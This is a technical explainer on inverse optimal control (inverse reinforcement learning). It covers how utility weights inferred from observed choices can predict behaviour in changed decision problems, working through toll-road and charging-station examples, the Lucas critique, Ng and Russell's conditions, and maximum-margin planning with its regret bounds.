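# Inverse optimal control: predicting behaviour in new decision problems by keeping the mapping from features to utility fixed

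## The problem of predicting choices when the options change

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring how much an agent values the different results of its actions from how it behaves. The agent may be a commuter choosing a road, a household choosing a car, or an expert steering a robot over rough ground. Machine-learning researchers mostly call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older name because reinforcement learning assumes that the workings of the world are unknown, whereas here the observer usually knows them and lacks only the agent's goals. Economists study a similar problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics.

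An estimate of what people value is mainly useful for predicting what they will choose when their options change. For example, a transport planner who knows which drivers pay to use an existing toll road may want to know who would pay to use a bridge that has not been built. There is no record of drivers' choices about the bridge, but the planner can predict them by assuming that drivers will keep trading time against money as they do now.

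### From utility to behaviour, and back

A decision problem consists of the options or states an agent faces, the effects of its actions, and the features of the outcomes. A feature is a measurable property of an outcome, such as travel time, toll or slope. Bagnell describes a road model in which every segment carries dozens or hundreds of them, including its gradient, its toll and whether it has a guarded left turn. Utility is a single number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. In the commonest model each feature has a utility weight, and utility is the weighted sum

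u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where x lists the features of an outcome and w lists the weights. The forward problem takes the weights as given and asks what the agent will do: it will pick the option with the highest u. The inverse problem takes the behaviour as given and asks which weights would produce it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it for agents who act in sequences.

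For such agents the standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to next state s′. It also has a reward r(s, a), which plays the part of utility at each step (engineers often work with its negative and call it cost), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. The best policy picks, in every state, the action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation:

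V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. The reward and the dynamics enter this equation as separate terms, so an analyst can replace one and keep the other.

For sequences of decisions, the calculation is longer but has the same form. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the feature totals the policy is expected to accumulate. Choosing a policy is then like choosing a route by using the weights to rank each route's combination of minutes, tolls and slopes.

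### A toll road and a new bridge

Suppose a driver pays a 4 euro toll to save 10 minutes. On another trip the same driver could save 5 minutes for 5 euros, and refuses. Only two features matter here, minutes and euros. Doubling both weights would leave every choice as it was, so the observer can fix the weight of a euro at 1 and ask only what a minute is worth. (Fixing it also disposes of a nuisance that Arora and Doshi mention, the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour whatever.)

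If a minute is worth v euros, the first choice implies that 10v is at least 4, so v is at least 0.40. The second implies that 5v is at most 5, so v is at most 1.00. This range is still wide, since its highest value is two and a half times its lowest.

Now a bridge opens that saves 12 minutes for a toll of 3 euros. The time saved is worth 4.80 euros at the lowest remaining value and 12 euros at the highest. Both exceed the toll, so the forecast is that the driver will use the bridge, whichever remaining weight is correct. The observer can make this forecast without knowing exactly what a minute is worth to this driver.

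The two observed choices don't determine whether the driver would use a bridge that saves 10 minutes for 7 euros. The time is worth between 4 and 10 euros, so the forecast depends on whether v is above or below 0.70, and it could be either. Even so, following a wrong forecast would cost the driver at most 3 euros. If the forecast is "use it" and v is really 0.40, the driver loses 7 − 4 = 3 euros. If the forecast is "avoid it" and v is really 1.00, the driver misses a gain of 10 − 7 = 3 euros.

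| New offer | Value of the time saved (euros) | Forecast | Largest cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes for 3 euros | 4.80 to 12.00 | use | none possible |
| 1 minute for 3 euros | 0.40 to 1.00 | refuse | none possible |
| 10 minutes for 7 euros | 4.00 to 10.00 | undetermined | 3 euros either way |
| 10 minutes for 6 euros | 4.00 to 10.00 | undetermined | 2 euros if the guess is "use", 4 if it is "refuse" |

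In the last row, the remaining weights give different predictions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle this. Some take any reward that fits the data and plan with it. For the 6 euro offer, the forecast then depends on an arbitrary choice, since v = 0.50 predicts refusal and v = 0.80 predicts use. Others minimise the worst possible loss. Here that means predicting "use", which can lose at most 2 euros, while predicting refusal can lose up to 4. A third group minimises the average loss over the remaining rewards. If all values between 0.40 and 1.00 count equally, this also predicts "use", with an average loss of about 0.33 euro against 1.33 for refusal. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but they also show that giving every reward equal weight is not fully neutral,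 because some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others.

All of this assumes that the driver cares only about minutes and euros and trades them off at a fixed rate. If the driver is also afraid of bridges, even the forecast in the first row will be wrong.

### Why a copied rule is not enough

Rules that copy the driver's choices without inferring utility can fail when the options change. The rule "take the toll road" does not apply to a bridge, and the broader rule "take whatever costs a toll" contradicts the driver's second choice. The rule "pay any toll up to 4 euros" fits both choices and covers new offers. But because it leaves out the time saved, it predicts that the driver would spend 3 euros to save a single minute, which every remaining value of v rules out.

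Copying past behaviour works well enough while the options stay the same, and sometimes when they change. Rawat and Rust point out that economists can predict the effect of some policy changes directly from past behaviour, provided the policy has varied enough in the past. Their example of a policy that has varied too little is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been one of the highest in the world and has seldom changed. Past data therefore contain little evidence of how Danes buy cars under a low tax. An analyst who estimates what Danes want from a car, and how much money matters to them, at least has a basis for calculating what they would buy.

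### Three ways a problem can change

Researchers observe behaviour in one decision problem, called the source problem, and want to predict it in another, called the target problem. These problems can differ in several ways, and evidence about one kind of difference may not apply to another.

The agent may face new options, such as the bridge, or pursue a new goal on a familiar map, such as reaching a town the driver has never visited. An added constraint also changes the options by removing some.

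The agent may also be in a new place that the same features describe. A robot that has learned from a teacher how much to avoid steep slopes and dense brush can score a hillside that was not in its training data, as long as its sensors can measure slope and brush there. But if the hillside has ice on it and no feature measures ice, the learned weights cannot account for it.

The last kind of change is in the dynamics, where the same actions lead to different results. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of recording drivers on a closed test track to build a controller for city streets. In a robotics laboratory, the mass or friction of an object may differ from one trial to the next. For the toll driver, suppose roadworks jam the old toll road on seven days in ten, so that it saves no time on those days. The options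 and the toll are unchanged, but the expected saving has fallen from 10 minutes to 3, which is worth between 1.20 and 3.00 euros. If the driver knows the new odds and cares about the average saving, every remaining weight now predicts that the driver will give up the toll road, while the copied rule still selects it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, refer to this kind of change when they write that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics of its training, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer. They add the qualification because behaviour under a single set of dynamics generally leaves part of the reward undetermined.

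Real changes are often mixed. Rain, for example, slows some roads and closes others. But the changes have a common form. In the source problem, the agent can reach a set X of feature bundles and chooses one of them, x*. This choice rules out all weights except those under which x* scores at least as well as everything else in X. The target problem replaces X with another set, X′, because of new options, new scenery or new dynamics, but the weights stay fixed. The forecast is whatever scores highest in X′ under the remaining weights, and it is definite when the same bundle scores highest under all of them.

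### The justification, and two words in it

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) present the ability to predict behaviour in new decision problems as a principal justification for inverse optimal control. They write that describing behaviour in terms of utility makes it possible to consider what would happen if the decision problem changed while the "interpretation of features into utilities" stayed the same. This allows prediction "in a no-regret or agnostic sense", they write, citing robots on novel terrain and route recommendations for drivers going to unseen destinations. Their paper extends the idea to games, where several agents act at once. The extended version of the same title (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) repeats the passage.

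"No-regret" concerns where the problems come from, while "agnostic" concerns the agent. A no-regret learner forecasts a long series of choices, sees the right answer after each, and ends up with an average loss close to that of the best fixed weights, however the series arose. Bagnell stresses that such results need no probabilistic assumptions, so the next problem need not resemble the last statistically. An agnostic guarantee holds even if no utility weights generated the behaviour, and Bagnell applies the word to methods that make no assumption about whether the person they imitate is optimising anything.

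A guarantee can be no-regret or agnostic without being both. In the main setting of *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), the options may change from round to round, but the agent always maximises one fixed utility, so the results are no-regret but not agnostic. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich claimed in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) that their method was agnostic about any real reward function, yet the method's regret theorem assumes that some weights fit every demonstration perfectly. A guarantee can also be agnostic about the agent and still require all the problems to be random draws from one source.

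Neither term implies that a particular forecast will be right. A driver might pay 4 euros to save 10 minutes on the way to work but refuse to pay 2 euros for the same saving on the way home. No single value of v fits both choices, because the first requires v to be at least 0.40 and the second requires it to be at most 0.20. If this driver can save 10 minutes for 3 euros every morning and evening, the best fixed value of time will be wrong on half the trips. A learner that does nearly as well meets its agnostic guarantee but is of little use to a planner. A guarantee about the long-run average is also of little help in forecasting the effect of a one-time event, such as the opening of a bridge.

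"Regret" itself has three meanings in this literature:

- Comparison regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight.
- Utility shortfall is the utility lost, by the agent's own utility, when the learner's predicted action replaces the agent's.
- Deviation regret is what a player in a game could gain by departing from the joint behaviour.

In the 2011 passage, "no-regret" refers to comparison regret, although "regret" means deviation regret nearly everywhere else in that paper. Papers on online inverse optimization, such as *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, use "regret" to mean the total utility shortfall over all rounds. The 3 euros at stake on the 7 euro bridge were one such shortfall. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives a good reason for measuring regret this way. Parts of the weights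 that never affect a choice cannot be learned from choices, so it makes little sense to penalise a learner for missing them.

A forecast can be wrong even when following it would cause only a small shortfall. If a minute is worth 0.69 euro to the driver, a forecast that the driver will cross the 7 euro bridge is wrong, but following it would leave the driver only 10 cents worse off. A navigation service can tolerate that error, but a planner who makes it for a thousand such drivers will overestimate the bridge's revenue by a thousand tolls.

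## The original argument that rewards carry over where copied behaviour does not

Waugh and colleagues' argument has roots in control theory, where engineers asked whether a given controller was optimal for some cost function, and in economics, where economists asked which parts of their models would still hold after a change in government policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as computer scientists formulated it around 2000, combines elements of both questions.

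### Kalman's question about control laws

Bagnell traces inverse optimal control to 1964 work by the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. Kalman took a system with a linear control law, a rule that sets the control in proportion to the system's state, and asked whether any cost function makes that law optimal. He answered the question for systems with one input and one output.

A one-dimensional case gives the flavour. Suppose a quantity x drifts away from zero and a controller pushes it back with force u, so that dx/dt = ax + u. The controller pays qx² + u² at every moment, where q is the penalty for being away from zero and the second term is the price of effort. The best law is then u = −kx, with

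k = a + √(a² + q).

Solving for q gives q = k(k − 2a), so an engineer who observes a = 1 and k = 3 can infer q = 3. Some control laws cannot be explained this way. If k = 1.5 instead, the controller still brings x back to zero, but q is −0.75, which would reward being away from zero.

Suppose the system changes so that a = 4. The copied law u = −3x is too weak for the stronger drift, and x grows without bound. An engineer who keeps the penalty q = 3 and solves the problem again gets k ≈ 8.4, which returns x to zero.

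Kalman's question concerned one given system, so it did not include this last step. Bagnell cites Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which appeared 36 years later, for the observation that costs generalise more broadly than policies.

### Lucas on rules that change with the policy

Economists made the same observation from failed forecasts. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the large statistical models economists used to compare government policies. These models consist of rules, fitted to past data, for how households and firms behave. But the rules are the best responses to the policies in force when the data were collected, so a new policy will change them.

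Lucas's simplest example is a household that spends a fixed share of its expected long-run income. Because some increases in income are temporary, the household raises its expectation only partly when its income rises, and raises it further if the rise persists. A statistician with enough data can fit a rule that predicts the household's spending well from its present and past income. Then the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 euros a year. If the household spends 90 per cent of its long-run income, its spending goes up by 90 euros at once. The fitted rule treats the supplement like any other rise. With a discount factor of 0.95, and a household that gives each year's income 0.7 times the weight of the following year's, the rule predicts an increase of 30 euros in the first year, 48 in the second and 61 in the third. The error shrinks over time in this case, but Lucas shows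 that it need not if the supplement keeps growing.

The errors can be large. Lucas compared firms that expect a tax credit on business investment to last with firms that expect it to come and go, and so hurry to invest while it is available. At the extremes, with a 14 per cent cost of capital and 15 per cent depreciation, the credit's effect on how much capital firms want is about seven times as large for the second group as for the first. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

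Another of Lucas's examples separates what changes from what stays. Sellers see the price in their own market and must guess whether a rise is local, in which case they should produce more, or part of general inflation. Their measured response to an unexpected rise in the general price level is the product of two numbers. One reflects technology and their willingness to work more now and less later, and Lucas expects it to be reasonably stable. The other is

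θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of local price movements and σ² the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If policy makes the general price level three times as variable, θ falls to one quarter and the measured response halves, though the sellers' tastes have not moved. The stable number plays the part of the utility weights, and σ² belongs to the decision problem.

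Lucas claimed little originality for this, and named Jacob Marschak's 1953 chapter on economic measurement among the discussions that had anticipated it. The chapter appeared in a volume of the Cowles Commission, an economics research group, and Heckman counts the idea of policy-invariant parameters among that group's legacies. Economists call a relationship structural if it stays the same under a stated class of policy changes.

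Two qualifications in Lucas's paper also matter for inverse optimal control. First, fitted rules can forecast well in the short run, and Lucas thought the models of the day did. Second, recomputing behaviour under a new policy works only if the people affected understand the policy. If a government changes taxes without explanation, an economist who knows exactly what households want still can't predict what they will do, because nobody knows what households expect.

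### The reward as the definition of a task

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, formulated the problem for machine learning. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of what the agent senses, along with a model of its surroundings.

Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward needs no revision, except that the observer has to extend it to cover any additional states in the new environment.

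The claim about slight changes is too strong as a general rule. In the control example, raising a from 1 to 1.1 moves the best k from 3 to about 3.15, and keeping the old law leaves the objective only 0.2 per cent above its minimum. Copying fails badly in that example only when the change is large. Discrete choices can be more sensitive, since a small change in the odds may switch the agent from one road to another, but the two roads are then nearly equally good, so the loss from copying is again small.

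Two years later, Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A Brown University lecture (2024) gives one practical use of an inferred reward, which is to optimise it on different hardware. A robot with longer legs than its teacher cannot copy the teacher's steps, but it can try to reach the same places with a similar kind of risk.

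These statements are about the agent's actual reward. An observer has only a reward that fits the agent's behaviour, and Ng and Russell themselves show mathematically that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### When a policy is optimal

Their result covers a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. In every state, call the action that the agent takes a₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

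(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. Pₐ is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state under action a. Pₐ₁ is the same table for the agent's own actions. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor (β in the Bellman equation above). The inequality has to hold in every row, and so in every state.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from Bellman's equation. If V lists the value of each state when the agent follows its policy, then V is today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state:

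V = R + γPₐ₁V, so V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R.

The entry of the inverse matrix for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s. Multiplying the matrix by R gives the value of each starting state.

The next step is to compare taking a₁ with taking a once and then returning to the policy. The reward R(s) doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels, and a₁ is at least as good when Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV. If no such switch helps in any state, V satisfies Bellman's equation and the policy is optimal; otherwise the policy is not optimal. Putting the formula for V into Pₐ₁V − PₐV ≥ 0 gives the condition.

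A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition, because any matrix times a list of zeros is a list of zeros. Any reward that is equal in all states also satisfies it, because V is then equal in all states too and it makes no difference where an action leads. Such rewards carry over to every new problem without contradiction, but they are useless for predicting behaviour there because they make every policy optimal.

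A taxi driver charges an electric car at one of three stations, A, B and C. From any station, the driver can choose any of the three for the next charge, and always chooses C. The value of being at a station is its own reward plus the discounted value of C, so always choosing C is optimal if and only if R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B). The driver's behaviour doesn't show whether A or B has the higher reward. If C closes, an observer who has inferred only a reward for each station has no basis for predicting which of the other two the driver will choose, even after watching the driver go to C for another year.

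### Three ways to pick one reward

The conditions are linear in R, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search the rewards that satisfy them. It also needs a criterion for choosing among those rewards. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for this choice and built them into three algorithms for different kinds of data.

The first algorithm takes the complete policy and finds a reward for each state of a finite problem. As The Gradient describes, it maximises the margin by which the agent's action is better than the next best one, summed over the states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty pushes most rewards to zero, and a cap on their size prevents the margin from growing without limit.

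For the taxi driver, with γ = 0.9 and rewards capped between −1 and 1, the program returns the following:

| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.35 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1.35 and 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is too heavy, the program returns the zero reward again. In the other rows, its rewards explain the choice of C but are always equal for A and B. An analyst who used them after C closed would predict that the driver is indifferent between A and B. That prediction comes from a selection rule that favours wide margins and small rewards, and the driver may like A far better. A sensible rule for choosing a reward that explains old behaviour may therefore be a poor one for predicting new behaviour.

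The second algorithm also takes the complete policy as input, but it handles problems with too many states to list, such as those where position varies continuously. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, like the driver's utility in the toll example, which keeps the optimality conditions linear in the weights. Each state and alternative action adds a condition, so there may be infinitely many, and the algorithm imposes them only at a sample of states. It still favours weights that separate the agent's action from the alternatives.

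The third algorithm uses only recorded trajectories, which are usually all that someone studying people has. It starts with a randomly generated policy and compares the average total of each feature under that policy with the average in the agent's record. It picks the weights under which the agent does better than that policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list of rivals. It then repeats the process, choosing new weights by comparing the agent with every policy on the list. If the agent and all the rival policies collect a feature in equal amounts, these comparisons provide no evidence about its weight.

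Ng and Russell demonstrated the algorithms on simple problems with either finite or continuous state spaces. One problem had a reward in a single state, and The Gradient reproduces their finding that a larger penalty gives a simpler estimate of the reward. In the abstract, they describe these as demonstrations of the algorithms and don't mention testing a recovered reward in a changed problem. The remark about transferability motivated the paper, and the theorem beside it concerns one policy under one set of dynamics.

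### Why the reward has to be built from features

A table that gives each state its own reward has no entry for a state the observer has never seen. Russell suggested that a reward can be extended to new states, but this leaves open where the new entries come from. The table may be uninformative even about states the observer has seen, as it was about stations A and B.

Features help with both difficulties. Suppose the wait is 5 minutes at C, 10 at A and 20 at B, and the driver cares only about waiting time. We then need to infer one weight, w, instead of three rewards. Choosing C implies that 5w ≥ 10w, so w cannot be positive. If we exclude w = 0, which gives the zero reward again, the driver dislikes waiting and will go to A if C closes. If a station D opens with a wait of 15 minutes, its reward under the same weight falls between those of A and B.

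The driver's behaviour is the same as before, so these forecasts depend on the observer's added assumption that the listed features cover what matters to the driver. If the driver goes to C for the coffee, that choice gives no support for ranking A, B and D by waiting time. Adding coffee to the list would make the assumption safer, but the observer would then have more to learn, and the choice of C would no longer settle whether the driver prefers A to B.

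### What the argument assumes

The observer infers weights from behaviour in the source problem, takes them to the target problem, and works out what an agent with those weights would do there. These steps rest on four premises:

- The agent approximately optimises. The first step needs this in the source problem, so that choices are evidence about weights. The last step needs it again in the target problem, so that weights imply choices.
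- The features capture what the agent cares about. Without this the first step credits one feature with the influence of another. The last step needs the features to describe the new outcomes as well.
- The mapping from features to utility does not depend on the problem. The middle step, taking the weights across, rests on this premise alone.
- The data narrow the mapping enough. The last step needs this to give a definite forecast, and how much is enough depends on the target problem.

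Ng and Russell's condition is exact, and "approximately" in the first premise is a later relaxation. Suppose the taxi driver goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. This is optimal only if each station is worth at least as much as the other two, so all three must be worth the same, and only a constant reward satisfies the condition. Waugh and colleagues raise the general difficulty that once the trivial rewards are excluded, there may be no reward left that makes the behaviour optimal. The driver may be careless, or may like variety, which a reward for the current station alone cannot represent. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the first premise has failed or the second.

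Lucas's point about unexplained policies means that the first premise can be used in the target problem only if the agent knows how the new problem works or the observer knows what the agent believes about it. A driver who has not heard about the roadworks will take the jammed toll road however little a minute is worth to them. This matters less in robotics, because the robot that plans with the learned reward uses the engineer's own model of the terrain.

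The third premise makes this an argument about transfer, and researchers have mostly assumed it. Amin, Jiang and Singh build it into a formal problem in which a machine acts for a person in one task after another and sees a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person. The person's reward stays the same while the tasks and their dynamics change. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list the claim that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task under "presupposition".

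Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, doubts that economists are entitled to assume that utility weights stay fixed, since there may be no parameters that are truly invariant to policy. But a forecast only needs the weights to stay the same under the change in question. A planner forecasting how drivers will respond to a new bridge needs them to value a minute of travel time as they did before it opened. The forecast does not depend on whether they would still do so if their wages doubled.

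## Learning bounds that assume no true utility

Waugh and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's paper and *Maximum Margin Planning* as their justification. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff and colleagues treat "plan with weights w" as a way of making predictions, and ask how close a learner can come to the best choice of w. They don't assume that the agent approximately optimises, so the teacher who supplies the examples may have any motive, even if no utility function could express it.

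### Fitting one set of weights to many maps

Each training example is a planning problem together with a teacher's solution. In the robot navigation that motivated the work, the problem is a grid map with a start, a goal and a list of features for each cell, and the solution is the teacher's path. The examples can have different maps, starts and goals, but the same list of weights w must apply to all of them. Ratliff and colleagues designed the method this way so that the learner could extrapolate to new maps and goals.

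Write f(y) for the feature totals of a path y, added up over its cells. The path's score is w·f(y), the weighted sum of those totals, and a planner that uses w returns the path with the highest score. The learner also needs a measure of how wrong a path is. The simplest is the loss L(y), the number of cells on y that the teacher's path avoids. (Smoothing this count, so that a path close beside the teacher's costs little, gave somewhat better results.)

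The method looks for weights under which the teacher's path yᵢ in example i beats every alternative by at least that alternative's loss:

w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y.

A path that strays from the teacher's by one cell must score at least one point less, and a path that strays by forty cells must score at least forty points less. Weights of zero pass Ng and Russell's test for any behaviour, but they fail this one because they give every path the same score.

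Often no weights satisfy all the constraints. The method therefore allows each example a shortfall, called slack, and minimises the average slack plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers small weights. At the solution each slack is only as large as it has to be, which gives a formula for it:

rᵢ(w) = max over y of [ w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) ] − w·fᵢ(yᵢ).

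This is the hinge loss, and it is never smaller than L(ŷ), the loss of the path ŷ that the planner would choose. The maximum is at least w·f(ŷ) + L(ŷ), and w·f(ŷ) is at least w·f(yᵢ) because the planner chooses the path with the highest w·f, so r(w) ≥ L(ŷ). Reducing the hinge loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the prediction error. The hinge loss is also convex in w, or bowl-shaped, so a learner can find its minimum by small downhill steps. The prediction error is not convex, because it stays flat as the weights change and then jumps when the planner switches paths.

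Evaluating the maximum means searching over all paths, and a large map has far too many to list. But the loss adds up cell by cell, just as the score does. If the learner adds one point to the score of every cell that the teacher avoided, an ordinary planner run on the altered map will find the maximising path, y⁺. One step of learning is then:

1. Run the planner on the altered map to get y⁺.
2. Compute g = f(y⁺) − f(yᵢ) + λw.
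3. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

The vector g is a subgradient, which generalises the slope to functions with kinks. With several examples, the learner averages the differences f(y⁺) − f(yᵢ) before taking the step. Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the problem as a single quadratic program, which is at least as hard to solve as a planning problem by linear programming, but their step-by-step method can use A*, a fast standard planner. They prove that small constant steps quickly bring the weights near the best solution, while steps that shrink like 1/t reach the solution itself, but more slowly.

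### One update by hand

A teacher drives from start to goal along six cells of road. The alternatives are to cut straight across four cells of grass, or to follow the road for three cells and then cross two cells of grass. The weights for road and grass cells both start at −1, so the planner initially prefers the path with the fewest cells. λ and the step size are both 0.1.

| Path | Road, grass | Loss | Score before | Score plus loss | Score after |
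|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 6, 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −2.34 |
| Straight across | 0, 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −5.56 |
| Half and half | 3, 2 | 2 | −5 | −3 | −3.95 |

The planner would go straight across, a loss of 4. That path also has the highest score plus loss, so it is y⁺, and the hinge loss is 0 − (−6) = 6. The subgradient is

g = (0, 4) − (6, 0) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (−6.1, 3.9),

and the new weights are (−1, −1) − 0.1 × (−6.1, 3.9) = (−0.39, −1.39).

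The step has lowered the cost of road and raised the cost of grass. Bagnell also describes the rule in terms of cost. It raises the cost of places that only the plan visits, lowers the cost of places that only the teacher visits, and leaves the cost of places that both visit unchanged. The planner now takes the teacher's path. The hinge loss is still 0.78, because the teacher's path scores 3.22 points more than the straight one and the required margin is 4, so further steps would change the weights again. If a step pushed the weight of road above zero, the planner could collect points by driving in circles. Ratliff and colleagues prevent this by setting any such weight back to zero.

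The weights apply to any map of road and grass. Suppose the road on another map takes 12 cells and a shortcut crosses 3 cells of grass. The road scores −4.68 and the shortcut −4.17, so we predict that the teacher would cross the grass.

### Planners as predictors to compete with

Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". They contrast it with feature matching, which assumes a near-optimal agent and aims at a guarantee for every linear reward at once. In their method, planning problems only give structure to the predictions. Each w defines a rule for predicting a path from any map, and the goal is to predict about as well as the best rule in that class. Similarly, a statistician can fit a straight line to data without believing that a line produced them, and can still prove that the fit is close to the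 best line.

Bagnell considers it unreasonable to believe that a teacher is truly an optimal controller for some simple decision process. In a later textbook draft, Bagnell adds that it is generally far too strict to assume that the true function lies in the learner's class.

On this reading, the transfer argument no longer has to assume that the agent optimises or that the mapping from features to utility is the same in every problem. A teacher who drives purely by habit can be predicted well if some weights happen to reproduce the habit, and poorly otherwise. Fixed weights are now a property of the predictors. If a teacher avoids grass on one map and seeks it out on the next, the theorems still hold, but the best fixed weights predict badly, to a degree that only data can determine, and the theorems' guarantees are correspondingly weak.

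### The bound for a long run of problems

In the online version, problems arrive one at a time. In round t the learner sees a map, plans a path ŷₜ with its current weights wₜ, and then sees the path that the teacher took. The learner's objective for the round is

cₜ(w) = rₜ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, supply the tool. They bound comparison regret, and they let the sequence of cost functions be arbitrary. Their argument needs only a few lines. The learner starts at w₁ = 0 and takes steps of size 1/(λt). Let w* be any fixed weights, and let Dₜ be the distance ‖wₜ − w*‖. Because of its quadratic term, cₜ curves upwards from any tangent, so

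cₜ(wₜ) − cₜ(w*) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − w*) − (λ/2)Dₜ².

Expanding the square of wₜ₊₁ − w* gives

gₜ·(wₜ − w*) = (λt/2)(Dₜ² − Dₜ₊₁²) + ‖gₜ‖²/(2λt).

Put the second line into the first, and the distance terms for round t become (λ/2)[(t − 1)Dₜ² − tDₜ₊₁²]. When we add up the rounds, each negative term cancels the next positive one, and what is left over is negative. The remaining terms are ‖gₜ‖²/(2λt). If no gₜ is longer than G, then over T rounds

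Σ cₜ(wₜ) − Σ cₜ(w*) ≤ (G²/2λ)(1 + ln T).

Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Mind the Duality Gap*, reach the same constant by a different proof. Since the prediction loss never exceeds the hinge loss, which in turn never exceeds cₜ, it follows that

Σ Lₜ(ŷₜ) ≤ Σ rₜ(w*) + (λ/2)T‖w*‖² + (G²/2λ)(1 + ln T).

The 2006 theorem covers only the realizable setting, in which some w* has zero hinge loss in every round and so reproduces every demonstration with the full margin. The first term on the right then vanishes. A year later, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich dropped this assumption in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* and included the term Σ rₜ(w*) in the bound, which makes the theorem agnostic.

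Both papers give the other two terms as λT‖w*‖² and (1/λ)(1 + ln T), and set λ = √(1 + ln T)/(‖w*‖√T). Each term then equals ‖w*‖√(T(1 + ln T)), so their sum is 2‖w*‖√(T(1 + ln T)). The final line in both papers lacks the factor of two.

A larger discrepancy concerns the features. The theorems assume that the feature vector of each state has length at most 1, but the update subtracts totals over whole paths, and the total for a path of 100 cells can have length 100. Let B be the greatest length of the difference between two paths' feature totals on one map. Each update makes the new weights an average of the old ones and a vector no longer than B/λ. So λwₜ is never longer than B, and G is at most 2B. With the best λ for that G, the bound becomes

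Σ Lₜ(ŷₜ) ≤ Σ rₜ(w*) + 2B‖w*‖√(T(1 + ln T)).

If B is 1, this is the printed result with the missing factor of two restored. In general, B grows with path length, although according to the 2006 paper the regret does not depend on the size of the policy. The largest possible loss also grows with path length, so the bound need not get worse relative to that loss.

The excess over the best weights grows more slowly than T, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, though slowly. In the worked example, weights of −0.1 for road and −1.15 for grass satisfy every margin exactly. Their length is about 1.15, and B is about 7.2. If the same weights satisfy every margin on a long series of similar maps, the bound allows an average of 3.9 wrong cells per map over 100 maps, 1.5 over 1,000 and 0.5 over 10,000. The worst path on the map has only 4 wrong cells, so the guarantee rules out almost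 nothing for the first hundred maps, even though a single update was enough to make the planner follow the teacher. To set λ this way, the learner also has to know T and ‖w*‖ in advance.

Approximate planners weaken the result further. Ratliff and colleagues show that if each subgradient is off by at most a fraction ε of the objective, the long-run average loss rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), or about 1.11 for an error of 10 per cent. But they point out that approximate planners don't produce the kind of subgradient this analysis needs.

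### The best weights pay more than their errors

The bound compares the learner's prediction errors with the hinge loss of the best weights, and this loss can be much larger than those weights' own errors. The driver in the earlier example accepts a saving of 10 minutes for 3 euros every morning and refuses it every evening. Let s be the score of accepting, let refusing score 0, and let a wrong forecast have a loss of 1. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) in the morning and max(0, 1 + s) in the evening, so it averages at least 1 per trip for any s. Fixed weights are wrong on half the trips, but their hinge loss is at least as large as the loss from being wrong on every trip.

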